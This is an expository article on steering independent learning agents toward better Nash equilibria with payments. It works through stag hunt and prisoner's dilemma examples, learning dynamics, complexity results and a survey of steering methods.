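# Steering independent learning agents toward Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria when their learning rules are unknown

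## What it means to steer learning agents

In the theory of learning in games, steering means changing the rewards of several agents while they are still learning, so that they settle on an outcome they would probably not have reached by themselves. The agents share an environment, and each adjusts its behaviour in response to its own rewards. An outside designer (also called a mediator, principal or planner) adds payments to those rewards. Steering can help because many games have more than one stable outcome, and without it the agents can settle on one that is worse for all of them than another. The task is harder when the designer does not know the agents' learning rules or preferences.

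### The stag hunt

The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose between hunting and gathering. Catching a stag takes both players, but either can gather alone. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
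| **Gather** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both hunt, each earns 5, and a player who switched to gathering would earn 4. If both gather, each earns 2, and a player who switched to hunting would earn nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria because neither player can gain by changing only its own action.

If the other player hunts with probability p, hunting earns 5p on average and gathering earns 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Hunting is therefore the better choice only when p is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the two actions earn the same, so there is a third equilibrium, in which both players hunt with probability 2/3 and earn about 3.33 each on average.

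Mutual hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both players earn more there than at the alternatives. Mutual gathering is the risk-dominant one. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) gives a simple test for risk dominance in symmetric two-by-two games of this kind: the risk-dominant action is the best response to an opponent who picks either action with equal probability. Against such an opponent, hunting earns 2.5 and gathering earns 3. Gathering is also favored when we compare the losses from deviating alone, since a player loses 1 by leaving mutual hunting but 2 by leaving mutual gathering. The stag hunt is interesting because payoff dominance and risk dominance, terms that go back to Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book on equilibrium selection, favor different equilibria.

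Huang and colleagues give the adoption of a new technology as a practical example. People can buy a cheap, unsustainable product or a sustainable one that costs more until enough buyers bring its price down. Everyone would eventually be better off with the sustainable product, but early buyers pay more and benefit only if others follow.

### Markov games and the better equilibrium

The matrix describes a single decision. For agents that act over time, researchers use the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and transition probabilities that depend on the current state and the actions of all the agents. In the finite-horizon form that Huang and colleagues study, play begins in a fixed state and lasts a fixed number of steps. The stag hunt is a Markov game with one state and one step.

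An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Three quantities measure how well a policy is doing:

- The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if everyone follows their current policies.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then returns to its policy.
- The advantage A(s, a) is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s). A positive advantage means that the action earns more than the agent's current average behaviour in that state.

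A Nash equilibrium of a Markov game is a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. Theorems about learning usually concern an approximate version, the ε-Nash equilibrium. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines this as a joint policy from which an agent can gain at most ε by changing only its own policy.

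A joint policy can also be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other joint policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual hunting is Pareto optimal, but mutual gathering is not, because switching from gathering to hunting raises both payoffs from 2 to 5. A designer who wants the agents to keep their policies after the payments stop needs a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. However, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that every joint policy is Pareto optimal in a fully competitive game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the criterion cannot rank the equilibria there. The criterion also counts only the agents inside the game, so firms that learn to collude may well reach an equilibrium that is better for all of them at their customers' expense.

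### How two learners end up gathering

An independent learner updates its own policy from its own feedback, without coordinating with the others. A common update rule is natural policy gradient. Each agent raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to how likely each action already was:

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) · exp(α · A(s, a))

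Here πₜ is the policy after t updates, α is the learning rate, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. Biologists and game theorists call this process replicator dynamics and usually study it in continuous time.

In the stag hunt, let x be the probability that the first agent hunts and y the probability that the second does. The advantage of hunting minus that of gathering is 5y − (2 + 2y) = 3y − 2, so one update multiplies the first agent's odds of hunting, x / (1 − x), by exp(α(3y − 2)). The odds rise when y is above 2/3 and fall when it is below.

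If both agents start out hunting with probability 0.7 and α is 0.01, the exponent is 0.001. Each agent hunts slightly more often, which makes hunting slightly more attractive to the other, and after roughly 660 updates both hunt 99 percent of the time. If both start at 0.6 instead, the exponent is −0.002. Each agent hunts slightly less often, which makes hunting less attractive to the other, and after roughly 460 updates both gather 99 percent of the time. Neither pair made an error, since every update moved each agent toward the action that gave it the higher payoff at the time.

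When the agents start on opposite sides of 2/3 they pull against each other, and the result depends on who gives way first. Panageas and Piliouras worked out the exact dividing line for this matrix in continuous time. Along any path of the dynamics, the difference between ⅔ ln x + ⅓ ln(1 − x) and the same expression in y stays constant. At the mixed equilibrium that difference is zero, so every starting point that leads there satisfies x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y). Apart from the diagonal x = y, the solution is the curve

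y = ½(1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²)).

Starting points above the curve lead to hunting, and those below it lead to gathering. If one agent starts at 0.5, the other must start above about 0.81 for both to end up hunting. The area below the curve is 73.6 percent of the square of possible starting points, so two agents with random initial policies reach gathering, the worse equilibrium, almost three times out of four.

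Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ran ordinary policy gradient in a stag hunt from a 21-by-21 grid of initial policies, and 27.0 percent of the runs ended in cooperation. That percentage is specific to ordinary policy gradient, though other learning rules come close to it.

### What convergence theorems leave open

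A large body of theory concerns whether independent learners converge, and in general they need not. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos et al., 2024) lists cycling and chaos among the possibilities. In matching pennies, a two-player zero-sum game, replicator dynamics circles the equilibrium without approaching it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-hard, even in one-shot games, so most researchers believe that no efficient method exists for the general case.

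Much of the work therefore focuses on potential games, in which there is a single function φ of the joint action such that whenever one agent alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as φ does. Agents that each work to increase their own reward are then all increasing φ, and their behavior eventually settles. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) proves convergence to Nash equilibria for the rule described above, and Jordan and Kamgarpour extend guarantees of this type to a class of games in which agents see only part of the state and never communicate.

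These theorems establish convergence to an equilibrium, but not which one. The stag hunt is a potential game, and one valid φ assigns 1 to mutual hunting, 2 to mutual gathering and 0 to the two mismatched outcomes. The agents climb φ, which is higher at the equilibrium with lower payoffs because it depends only on what each agent gains or loses by moving alone, not on what both would gain by moving together. Outside potential games, policy gradient converges to a sufficiently stable equilibrium from nearby starting policies, but as Shcherbinin and colleagues note, this result assumes that learning has already reached the right neighbourhood.

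The learning rule affects how often agents reach the better equilibrium. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, compared replicator dynamics with gradient descent, under which an agent moves its probabilities straight along its own payoff gradient. Both reach some Nash equilibrium in almost all potential games. In the symmetric two-by-two games they analysed, gradient descent reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often than replicator dynamics if and only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. In the stag hunt above, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is not risk-dominant, and gradient descent reaches it less often. Under gradient descent, the line x + y = 4/3 separates the starting points that lead to each equilibrium, and 2/9 of the square, about 22 percent, leads to hunting.

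More training does not help either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a coordination game in which independent learners that never stop exploring favour an equilibrium worth 3 over one worth 4, because the lower-value equilibrium holds up better when a partner makes mistakes. More samples, a larger network or a better learning rate would not close the gap, but changing how the agents learn can. The paper names two such changes, optimistic initial estimates and leniency toward a partner's early errors. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) design a rule under which agents explore less the better they are doing. In the long run, the rule selects play that approximately maximises the payoff of the worst-off agent, which in the stag hunt favours hunting the stag. When Shcherbinin and colleagues let each agent take account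 of its effect on the other's future learning, the share of starting points that led to cooperation rose from 27.0 to 42.6 percent.

All of these remedies require access to the agents' learning algorithms. Regulators, platforms and funders of new technology rarely have that access, so they are left with changing the agents' payoffs.

### The designer and two kinds of ignorance

A steering payment is a non-negative reward that the designer adds to an agent's own reward. The agents learn as before, but from the sum of the two. A steering strategy is the designer's rule for choosing the next payments based on what it has observed so far. The designer wants to bring the agents' final policies close to the target while keeping the total payments low.

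The stag hunt shows why steering need not be expensive. If the designer promises 2.1 to any agent who hunts while the other gathers, a lone hunter earns 2.1, compared with 2 from gathering. A hunter with a partner still earns 5, compared with 4 from gathering, so hunting is better whatever the other agent does. Under natural policy gradient, the exponent in the update changes from α(3y − 2) to α(0.1 + 0.9y), which is positive for every y, so the agents move toward hunting from any starting point where both actions have positive probability. The designer pays only when the two actions differ, which happens less often as both agents learn to hunt. Once both agents hunt with probability above 2/3, the designer can withdraw the offer and they will still converge to hunting.

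This small scheme relies on knowing the agents' payoffs and their learning rule. A designer who underestimated the appeal of gathering and promised only 1 would lower the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2 without removing it. Agents starting at 0.6 would then end up hunting, but agents starting at 0.4 would still end up gathering. The designer needs the learning rule to predict how far and how soon a given payment will move the agents. An agent with a very low learning rate may still be below the threshold when the designer's time runs out, and an agent that ignores small differences in reward may not respond at all.

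Researchers have tried to assume little about how agents learn, and two assumptions have become standard. One is that agents are Markovian learners, meaning that each agent's next policy depends only on the current policies and the current rewards, including any payment. The update may be random, and several agents' updates may be correlated. Natural policy gradient is an example. Huang and colleagues defend the assumption partly by noting that people overweight recent experience when they make decisions.

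The alternative is the no-regret learner. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total reward its best fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents and payments, minus what the agent earned. For a no-regret learner, regret divided by T tends to zero as T grows. This condition doesn't specify how the agent picks its moves, only that it doesn't go on missing a better fixed strategy forever. The condition alone doesn't prevent a bad outcome. For example, two agents that gather in every round have no regret, because gathering is the best fixed strategy against a partner who always gathers.

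The classes of Markovian and no-regret learners overlap, but neither contains the other. Replicator dynamics in continuous time belongs to both. A designer who assumes Markovian learners may be able to predict their next step from the current one. No-regret learners may not follow a stable rule, so the designer must find payments that work for any behavior that satisfies their regret bound.

### Where the problem came from

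Harsanyi and Selten asked which equilibrium rational players should expect of one another. Later work studied how an outsider could influence the outcome. In 2004 Monderer and Tennenholtz studied what an outsider must promise to make a chosen outcome dominant for every player, and observed that the outsider can end up paying nothing only if that outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The offer to the lone hunter is such a promise. Balcan and colleagues imagined a public campaign that moves a population from a bad equilibrium to a better one, though a later version of their scheme assumed that people would follow the advice they received, even against their own interest.

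A parallel literature on incentive design treated the designer's problem as optimisation, with the agents' equilibrium as a constraint. Huang and colleagues observe that many of its gradient-based methods need strong assumptions, such as a unique equilibrium. A stag hunt violates that assumption because it has more than one equilibrium. Control theorists computed interventions for evolutionary games, but they took the players' behaviour as given.

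The steering problem in its present form dates from 2023, when Zhang, Farina and colleagues circulated the first version of *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026). They began with a stag hunt in which learners from three of four marked starting points ended at the worst equilibrium, and asked whether a mediator could correct this with payments that shrink to zero on average. Their mediator knows the game and a bound on the agents' regret. In two 2024 papers, the designer has no regret bound and must instead infer the learning dynamics from observation. Huang and colleagues study Markov games with known payoffs and give the designer a finite list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct. Canyakmaz and colleagues study one-shot games, also with known payoffs, and fit a model of the dynamics to a handful of observations without such a list.

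All three assume that the agents' payoffs are known. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) drops this assumption. Its mediator knows the structure of the game and her own objective, but sees only the outcome reached in each round and has to infer what the agents want from how they respond to her payments. She relies on a somewhat stronger regret assumption than usual. The agents must have low regret separately within each context that she announces to them before play.

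## Setting the target and the terms of the intervention

A designer must decide what counts as success before working out any payments. Huang and colleagues express this as a goal function, which scores the agents' joint policy when steering ends. The score can measure how close the agents come to a particular policy. If the designer cares only about results, it can be total welfare, the sum of the agents' expected returns from the game itself. The designer may also have its own interests. In one experiment, it benefits only if all ten agents choose action A, so the score is the product of their probabilities of choosing A.

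In the stag hunt, mutual hunting also maximises total welfare, which is 4 + 6xy if the agents hunt with probabilities x and y. Goals can conflict when a game has unequal outcomes. Suppose one equilibrium pays the agents 9 and 1, and another pays them 4 each. Both may be Pareto optimal. The sum is higher for the unequal outcome (10 against 8), but the product is higher for the equal one (16 against 9). Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, cover both goals with a weighted sum of increasing functions of the agents' returns. Adding the logarithms of the returns ranks outcomes in the same order as the product, and the weights let the designer count some agents more than others.

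### Why the target should be an equilibrium

A goal function can give its highest score to a policy that is not a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, first published in 2004, worked out what such a target costs. Their designer promises non-negative payments that depend on what everyone does, and assumes only that no player uses a dominated strategy, one that some other strategy sometimes beats and never does worse than. The least the designer must actually pay to secure an outcome z is

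k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is that player's part in the outcome and z₋ᵢ is the other players' part. Each term is the most that one player could gain by deviating alone, and the designer has to match that gain. The designer must also promise enough to make zᵢ attractive when others deviate, but pays nothing on those promises if everyone plays z.

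At a Nash equilibrium every term is zero, so a designer can make any pure Nash equilibrium dominant without paying anything in the end. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, and sharing halves the payoff. The designer promises 10 to the first agent if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other agent does, the first agent now does best with the fast provider and the second does best with the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the designer owes neither payment.

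This works only if the agents believe the promise and the designer can observe their actions. Dominance in this sense allows ties at the target, so learners need an additional incentive. Zhang and colleagues break the ties with a small bonus for playing the target action.

If the target is not a Nash equilibrium, the designer must make payments every time the agents play. When the payments stop, at least one agent can earn more by deviating, and an agent that learns from rewards will tend to discover this. Some equilibria are also unstable. In the stag hunt, for example, a slight change in either agent's behaviour can lead the agents away from the mixed equilibrium. The safest target is an equilibrium in which every agent would strictly lose by deviating alone.

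Finding the cheapest scheme is much harder when the designer would accept any outcome from a set. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that deciding whether a given sum is enough is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Part of the difficulty is that the designer can choose which acceptable outcomes to keep. In an example from *Game Implementation* (2022), the designer would accept either of two strategies from one player but makes only one of them worth playing.

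### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. By the formula above, the designer must pay 2 per player, or 4 per round, to sustain it. Cooperation raises the players' total payoff from 2 to 6, so the designer spends exactly as much as the players gain.

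Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose that the state is the previous round's moves and that each agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per round. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied two learners that take turns finding the best policy against each other. One policy they examined is grim trigger, which cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round and otherwise defects. Against a grim-trigger opponent, an agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 0.5 or more, and strictly better above 0.5. Mutual grim trigger is then a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium that needs no lasting payments.

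Always defecting is still an equilibrium at every discount factor, so the repeated game has the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose each agent chooses between always defecting and grim trigger, and play begins as if both had just cooperated. Grim trigger is the better choice when the other agent uses it with probability above (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1). This threshold is 1/2 when γ is 0.6 and 1/17 when γ is 0.9, so patient agents need much less steering.

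Usui and Ueda checked all sixteen deterministic policies that depend only on the previous round. With the payoffs above, only grim trigger and always defecting form symmetric equilibria. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, fails because their test requires the best action after every possible previous round. After a lone defection, two tit-for-tat players alternate between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 they could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that tit-for-tat is still a Nash equilibrium when the future matters enough, since a Nash equilibrium only has to be optimal along the path that play takes.

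The equilibrium also depends on what the state records. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a delayed grim trigger that reacts only to the round before last. A defector gets two profitable rounds before the punishment starts, so the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Learners can also hold a policy that is not an equilibrium because they lack experience. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, against a fixed grim-trigger opponent. The agent's discount factor was 0.2, below the threshold of 0.4 for the payoffs in that simulation, so it should have learned to defect, but it learned grim trigger. Its first defection ended cooperation for good, so it could update its estimate of that defection's value only once. When the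 opponent made mistakes 1 percent of the time, cooperation could resume, and the agent learned to defect as the theory predicts. A designer who sees agents stay at a target for a while therefore can't conclude that it is an equilibrium.

If the players know which round is last, the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. This means their moves in the second-to-last round can't affect what follows, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Constant defection is the only equilibrium that remains optimal at every point of the game. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except near the end.

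The designer can fix this without paying in every round. Suppose it pays each player an extra 2.1 for mutual cooperation in the last round only, and the state records whether anyone has defected. Cooperating in the last round now earns 5.1 against a cooperator, compared with 5 for defecting, while mutual defection is still an equilibrium of that round. The players can therefore cooperate in the last round if nobody has defected earlier, and defect otherwise. A player who defects before the last round then gains 2 immediately but loses at least 4.1 later. The designer must pay 4.2 every time the agents play the full game, however many rounds it has.

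### Finding the best equilibrium

The best equilibrium is easy to see in these small games, but there is probably no efficient way to find it in general. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that even in symmetric two-player games it is NP-hard to decide whether any Nash equilibrium reaches a given total welfare, or whether any is Pareto optimal. They turn a logical formula into a game that always has an equilibrium where both players get a payoff of 0. The game has another equilibrium, where both get 1, exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. An efficient test for good equilibria would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem efficiently. For Markov games, they show that even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as these problems and probably harder.

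Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not make the target much easier to compute. Austrin and Braverman (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, describe a simple algorithm that finds a best-value ½-approximate equilibrium. They show that any better approximation is as hard as finding a large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent could gain up to 0.5 by leaving a ½-approximate equilibrium, so it makes a poor steering target.

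These are worst-case results, and a designer can search a small game exhaustively, but the search soon becomes too large as the game grows. Three agents with three actions in each of three states have 27 deterministic policies each, which makes 19,683 joint policies. With ten states, there are about 200 trillion joint policies. In a large game, the designer may have to choose a target that is known to be good without knowing whether it is the best.

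### Measuring the result

Huang and colleagues judge a steering strategy by two numbers. Let η be the goal function, T the number of learning steps, πₜ the joint policy at step t and uₜ the payments offered at that step. The steering gap is

Δ = E[max η(π) − η(πₜ₌T₊₁)],

the expected difference between the best possible score and the score of the final policy. The steering cost is

C = E[Σₜ Σₙ Jₙ(πₜ; uₜ)],

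where Jₙ(πₜ; uₜ) is the payment that agent n can expect from one play of the game at step t. The cost counts what the designer actually pays, not what it promises.

The stag hunt shows the trade-off between closing the gap and keeping the cost low. Suppose both agents start by hunting with probability 0.6 and follow natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.01, and the designer offers each agent 2.1 whenever it hunts alone. If the designer keeps the offer open, both agents hunt 99 percent of the time after about 475 steps, at a total cost of roughly 200. If it withdraws the offer when both hunt with probability 0.7, it spends only about 60, but the agents need about 730 steps to reach the same point. With total welfare as the goal and a deadline of 500 steps, the gap is about 0.1 if the offer stays open and about 0.84 if it is withdrawn.

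Zhang and colleagues instead define their goal in terms of average play. They compare how often each outcome occurs over T rounds with how often it would occur at the target, and add up the absolute differences. This sum, which they call the directness gap, must tend to zero as T grows. The average payment per round must also tend to zero, though the total payment may keep growing.

Agents can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Suppose two agents hunt in every round except the perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). After 10,000 rounds they have gathered in only 100, so the directness gap is 0.02, yet they are gathering in the last round. Two agents that gather for 9,900 rounds and then hunt for 100 have a perfect final policy and a directness gap of 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. Average play suits a designer who benefits from every round, such as the operator of a road network.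 The final policy matters more to a designer who wants to stop paying and have the agents keep playing well, though neither measure shows whether they will.

### Payments, limits and advice

Most steering models rule out fines, because an outside party usually cannot make the agents pay. If the agents learn by natural policy gradient, the designer can use bonuses instead, since learning depends only on differences in payoff between actions. A bonus of 1 for hunting has the same effect on learning as a fine of 1 for gathering, but the designer has to pay the bonus.

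A cap on each payment is a more serious limit. Suppose the designer can pay each agent at most 1 per round in the stag hunt. Paying only lone hunters lowers the threshold for hunting from 2/3 to 1/2, as before. Paying every hunter lowers it to 1/3, but the designer then pays both agents whenever they hunt together. A tight cap can therefore force the designer to use a scheme that costs more at the target.

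A total budget instead limits the sum of all payments. A fixed budget can be enough when the designer can predict the agents' learning, as in the example with the deadline. But Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed budget is enough for every group of no-regret learners over unlimited time.

The designer may also be able to advise the agents by privately recommending an action to each. In the game with two service providers, each agent earns 3.6 in the mixed equilibrium, where both choose the fast provider with probability 4/5 and often collide. A designer could instead send one agent to each provider, tossing a coin to decide which agent goes where. Each would then earn 5 on average, and neither could gain by disobeying. This arrangement is called a correlated equilibrium, and Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a designer with a suitable device for sending recommendations can implement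 any correlated equilibrium at no cost. Without advice, steering cannot reach some mixed targets. Even with advice, the best target can be hard to find. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Roughgarden that computing the best correlated equilibrium exactly is NP-hard in many classes of games with several players.

### One run without resets

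Reinforcement learning usually relies on trial and error over many episodes that start the same way. Someone designing incentives for people or firms can't restart them this way, because they won't forget what they have learned. Huang and colleagues therefore allow only one run with the real agents. The designer can practice as often as it likes on simulators of the learning rules it considers possible, but it must prepare a strategy that responds to whatever happens in the real run.

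In this setting, even observing the agents adds to the designer's costs. If the designer watches the two stag hunters for 100 steps without paying them, their probability of hunting falls from 0.6 to about 0.53. Bringing them back to 0.6 with the lone-hunter payment costs about 50, nearly as much as taking them from 0.6 to 0.7. If the designer owns the agents or can restore them from saved copies, it can run repeated trials and loses only time when an attempt fails.

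### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the designer knows about the payoffs and the learning rule, and on whether the designer sees the agents' policies or only their moves. In a one-shot game with a pure target, the method of Zhang and colleagues requires seeing only the moves. In a game with several stages, the designer can't tell from the moves what an agent would have done in situations that never arose.

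Control theorists have developed methods for designers who do not know the agents' preferences. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) estimates private costs from noisy responses while adjusting the incentives, in games with continuous actions. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) does the same for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and deliberately varies the incentives slightly to make the agents' responses informative. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) does not require the designer to know the learning rule, and changes the incentives more slowly than the agents learn. It assumes that under any fixed incentive the agents converge to the corresponding equilibrium wherever they start. The stag hunt without payments violates this assumption because the equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start.

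| Payoffs | Learning rule | Designer sees | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Policies | Plan the payments in advance by reinforcement learning or control (Huang and colleagues) |
| Known | One of a few candidates | Policies | Revise the probability of each candidate and adapt the payments (Huang and colleagues) |
| Known | One of many candidates | Policies | Identify the rule first, then steer (Huang and colleagues) |
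| Known | No list of candidates | Policies | Fit a model to a few observations, then steer (Canyakmaz and colleagues) |
| Known | Low regret, with a known bound | Policies, or moves in a one-shot game | Make the target action best whatever the others do (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Known | Low regret, with a known bound | Moves in a game with several stages | Allow larger payments per round as the run gets longer (Zhang and colleagues) |
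| Unknown | Low regret within each announced context | Outcomes | Infer preferences from responses to payments (Yorulmaz and Başar) |
| Unknown | Agents respond with the equilibrium for each incentive | Noisy responses | Estimate preferences while adjusting incentives (*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*) |
| Unknown | Unknown, but converges under any fixed incentive | Actions | Change incentives slowly (*Incentive Design without Hypergradients*) |

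All of these methods require the power to change payoffs. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) examines when an ordinary player without that power can steer a common family of no-regret learners through its own moves alone.

### Writing the learning rules instead

A designer who controls the agents' software can build equilibrium selection into the learning rules without making any payments. Kiremitci and colleagues do this for Markov games in which each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The agents communicate only by each broadcasting a single bit after every exploration phase.

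At the start of a phase, every agent picks a deterministic policy at random and follows it except for occasional random actions. It uses its rewards to estimate how well the policy did and how well its best response would have done. If the policy did worse by more than a set tolerance, the agent broadcasts "discontent". Otherwise it broadcasts "content" with a probability that rises with its own return. Each agent counts how often it used each policy in phases where everyone was content, and finally commits to the policy with the highest count.

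The random signals make the agents favour high welfare without revealing their returns. In the stag hunt, suppose that a satisfied agent with return U broadcasts "content" with probability (1/2)⁵⁻ᵁ. When both agents hunt, both always broadcast "content". When both gather, each broadcasts it with probability 1/8, so both broadcast it with probability 1/64. When only one hunts, neither is playing a best response, so both are discontent. Because the agents try all four combinations equally often, they hunt in 64 times as many of the phases where both are content as they gather in.

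Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected welfare lost relative to the best equilibrium grows logarithmically with time, apart from a term proportional to the rate of random actions times the elapsed time. They assume that the best equilibrium is unique, that it is far enough ahead of the next best for the signals to distinguish them, and that each phase is long enough for accurate estimates. In simulations with 19,683 joint policies, welfare approached the optimum for both the sum and the product of returns. The version that explores first and then commits used a million exploration phases of 200 or 250 steps each, or about 50 trials per joint policy. Testing every joint policy that many times would be impractical in a much larger game.

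The method also relies on every agent following the protocol. An agent that makes its "content" signal more sensitive to its own return gains more weight in the welfare function that the group ends up maximising. An engineer who programs a fleet of robots can prevent this, but a regulator dealing with competing firms or a platform whose users bring their own software cannot, so they have to use payments and advice.

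## Computing payments when the learning rule is known

The simplest case is a designer who knows the game, sees the agents' policies and knows exactly how the agents update them. Few real designers know this much, but several methods for less informed designers reduce their problem to this one. Knowing the learning rule can also determine whether steering is possible. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied a player who doesn't know its opponent's payoffs and wants to steer the opponent toward a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best outcome the player could get by committing to a strategy first. They proved that this is impossible if the player knows only that the opponent is a no-regret learner.

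### Steering as a Markov decision process

Huang and colleagues treat steering as a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting over time. It has four parts:

- The state is the agents' current joint policy πₜ.
- The action is the set of payments uₜ that the designer offers, each between 0 and a cap U.
- The transition is the learning rule, which produces the next policy πₜ₊₁ from πₜ and the modified rewards r + uₜ.
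- The reward is minus the expected payment at each step, plus a multiple of the goal function after the last step.

The agents may be playing a Markov game, so "state" has two meanings. A state of the game is a situation the agents face during play. A state of the designer's problem is a description of how the agents behave in every situation, and it changes once per policy update.

In the stag hunt, the designer's state consists of the two agents' probabilities of hunting. The state grows quickly in larger games. With three agents, three actions each, three game states and ten time steps, describing the agents' policies takes 180 numbers. A full set of payments, with a separate amount for every joint action, takes 2,430.

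Because the agents are Markovian learners, the designer can predict the effect of a payment from their current policies, and can choose payments using only those policies and the number of steps left. If the agents' updates also depend on their last few policies and rewards, Huang and colleagues include those in the state, which works as long as the memory is short. The approach also extends to some games with continuous actions, such as linear-quadratic games, where a matrix describes each agent's policy and the designer can track its entries.

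### A formula for the payments

For natural policy gradient, the designer can calculate suitable payments directly. Each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(α · A), so after T updates with the same advantage ν(a | s) each time, the policy is proportional to π₁(a | s) · exp(αT · ν(a | s)). To end at a target policy π̃, the designer needs

ν(a | s) = (1 / αT) · log[π̃(a | s) / π₁(a | s)].

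Actions that the target uses more often than the starting policy need a positive advantage, and the others need a negative one.

The game already gives each action some advantage A(a | s), so the payments only have to make up the difference, d = ν − A. Some of these differences are negative, which would mean fines, so Huang and colleagues adjust them in two steps. They first subtract the average of d in each state, weighted by the agent's current policy. They then find the lowest value left in any state at that time step and subtract it everywhere:

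u(s, a) = d(s, a) − E[d(s, ·)] − min over all states and actions of (d − E[d]).

No payment is now negative, and the smallest is zero. Neither subtraction affects learning within a state, since only differences between actions matter.

The first subtraction matters in games with several states. It makes the agent's expected payment the same in every state, so the agent can't earn more by moving to another state. Without it, payments at later time steps would change the advantages of earlier actions. However, the average payment in every state must then match the largest average that any state needs. The formula therefore shows that steering is possible, but using it can be expensive.

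Huang and colleagues prove that these payments can steer agents that know their advantages exactly from any starting policy to any target policy in any number of steps, even one. Both policies must give every action a positive probability, because natural policy gradient cannot raise a probability from zero or lower a positive one to exactly zero. If the best policy is deterministic, the designer instead targets that policy mixed with a small amount of random play. This lowers the score only slightly if the goal function is Lipschitz, meaning that the change in score is at most proportional to the change in policy.

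The designer also needs a high enough cap on payments. In a game of H time steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem asks for

U ≥ 2H + (2 / αT) · max |log(π̃ / π₁) − E[log(π̃ / π₁)]|.

With more steps, the designer can move the agents more slowly, which reduces the second term. The first term remains because the designer must still outweigh the agents' own incentives.

### From 0.3 to 0.9 in the stag hunt

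Suppose both stag hunters start by hunting with probability 0.3, the learning rate is 0.01, and the designer has 500 steps to bring them to 0.9. Without payments they would end up gathering, because they start below the threshold of 2/3.

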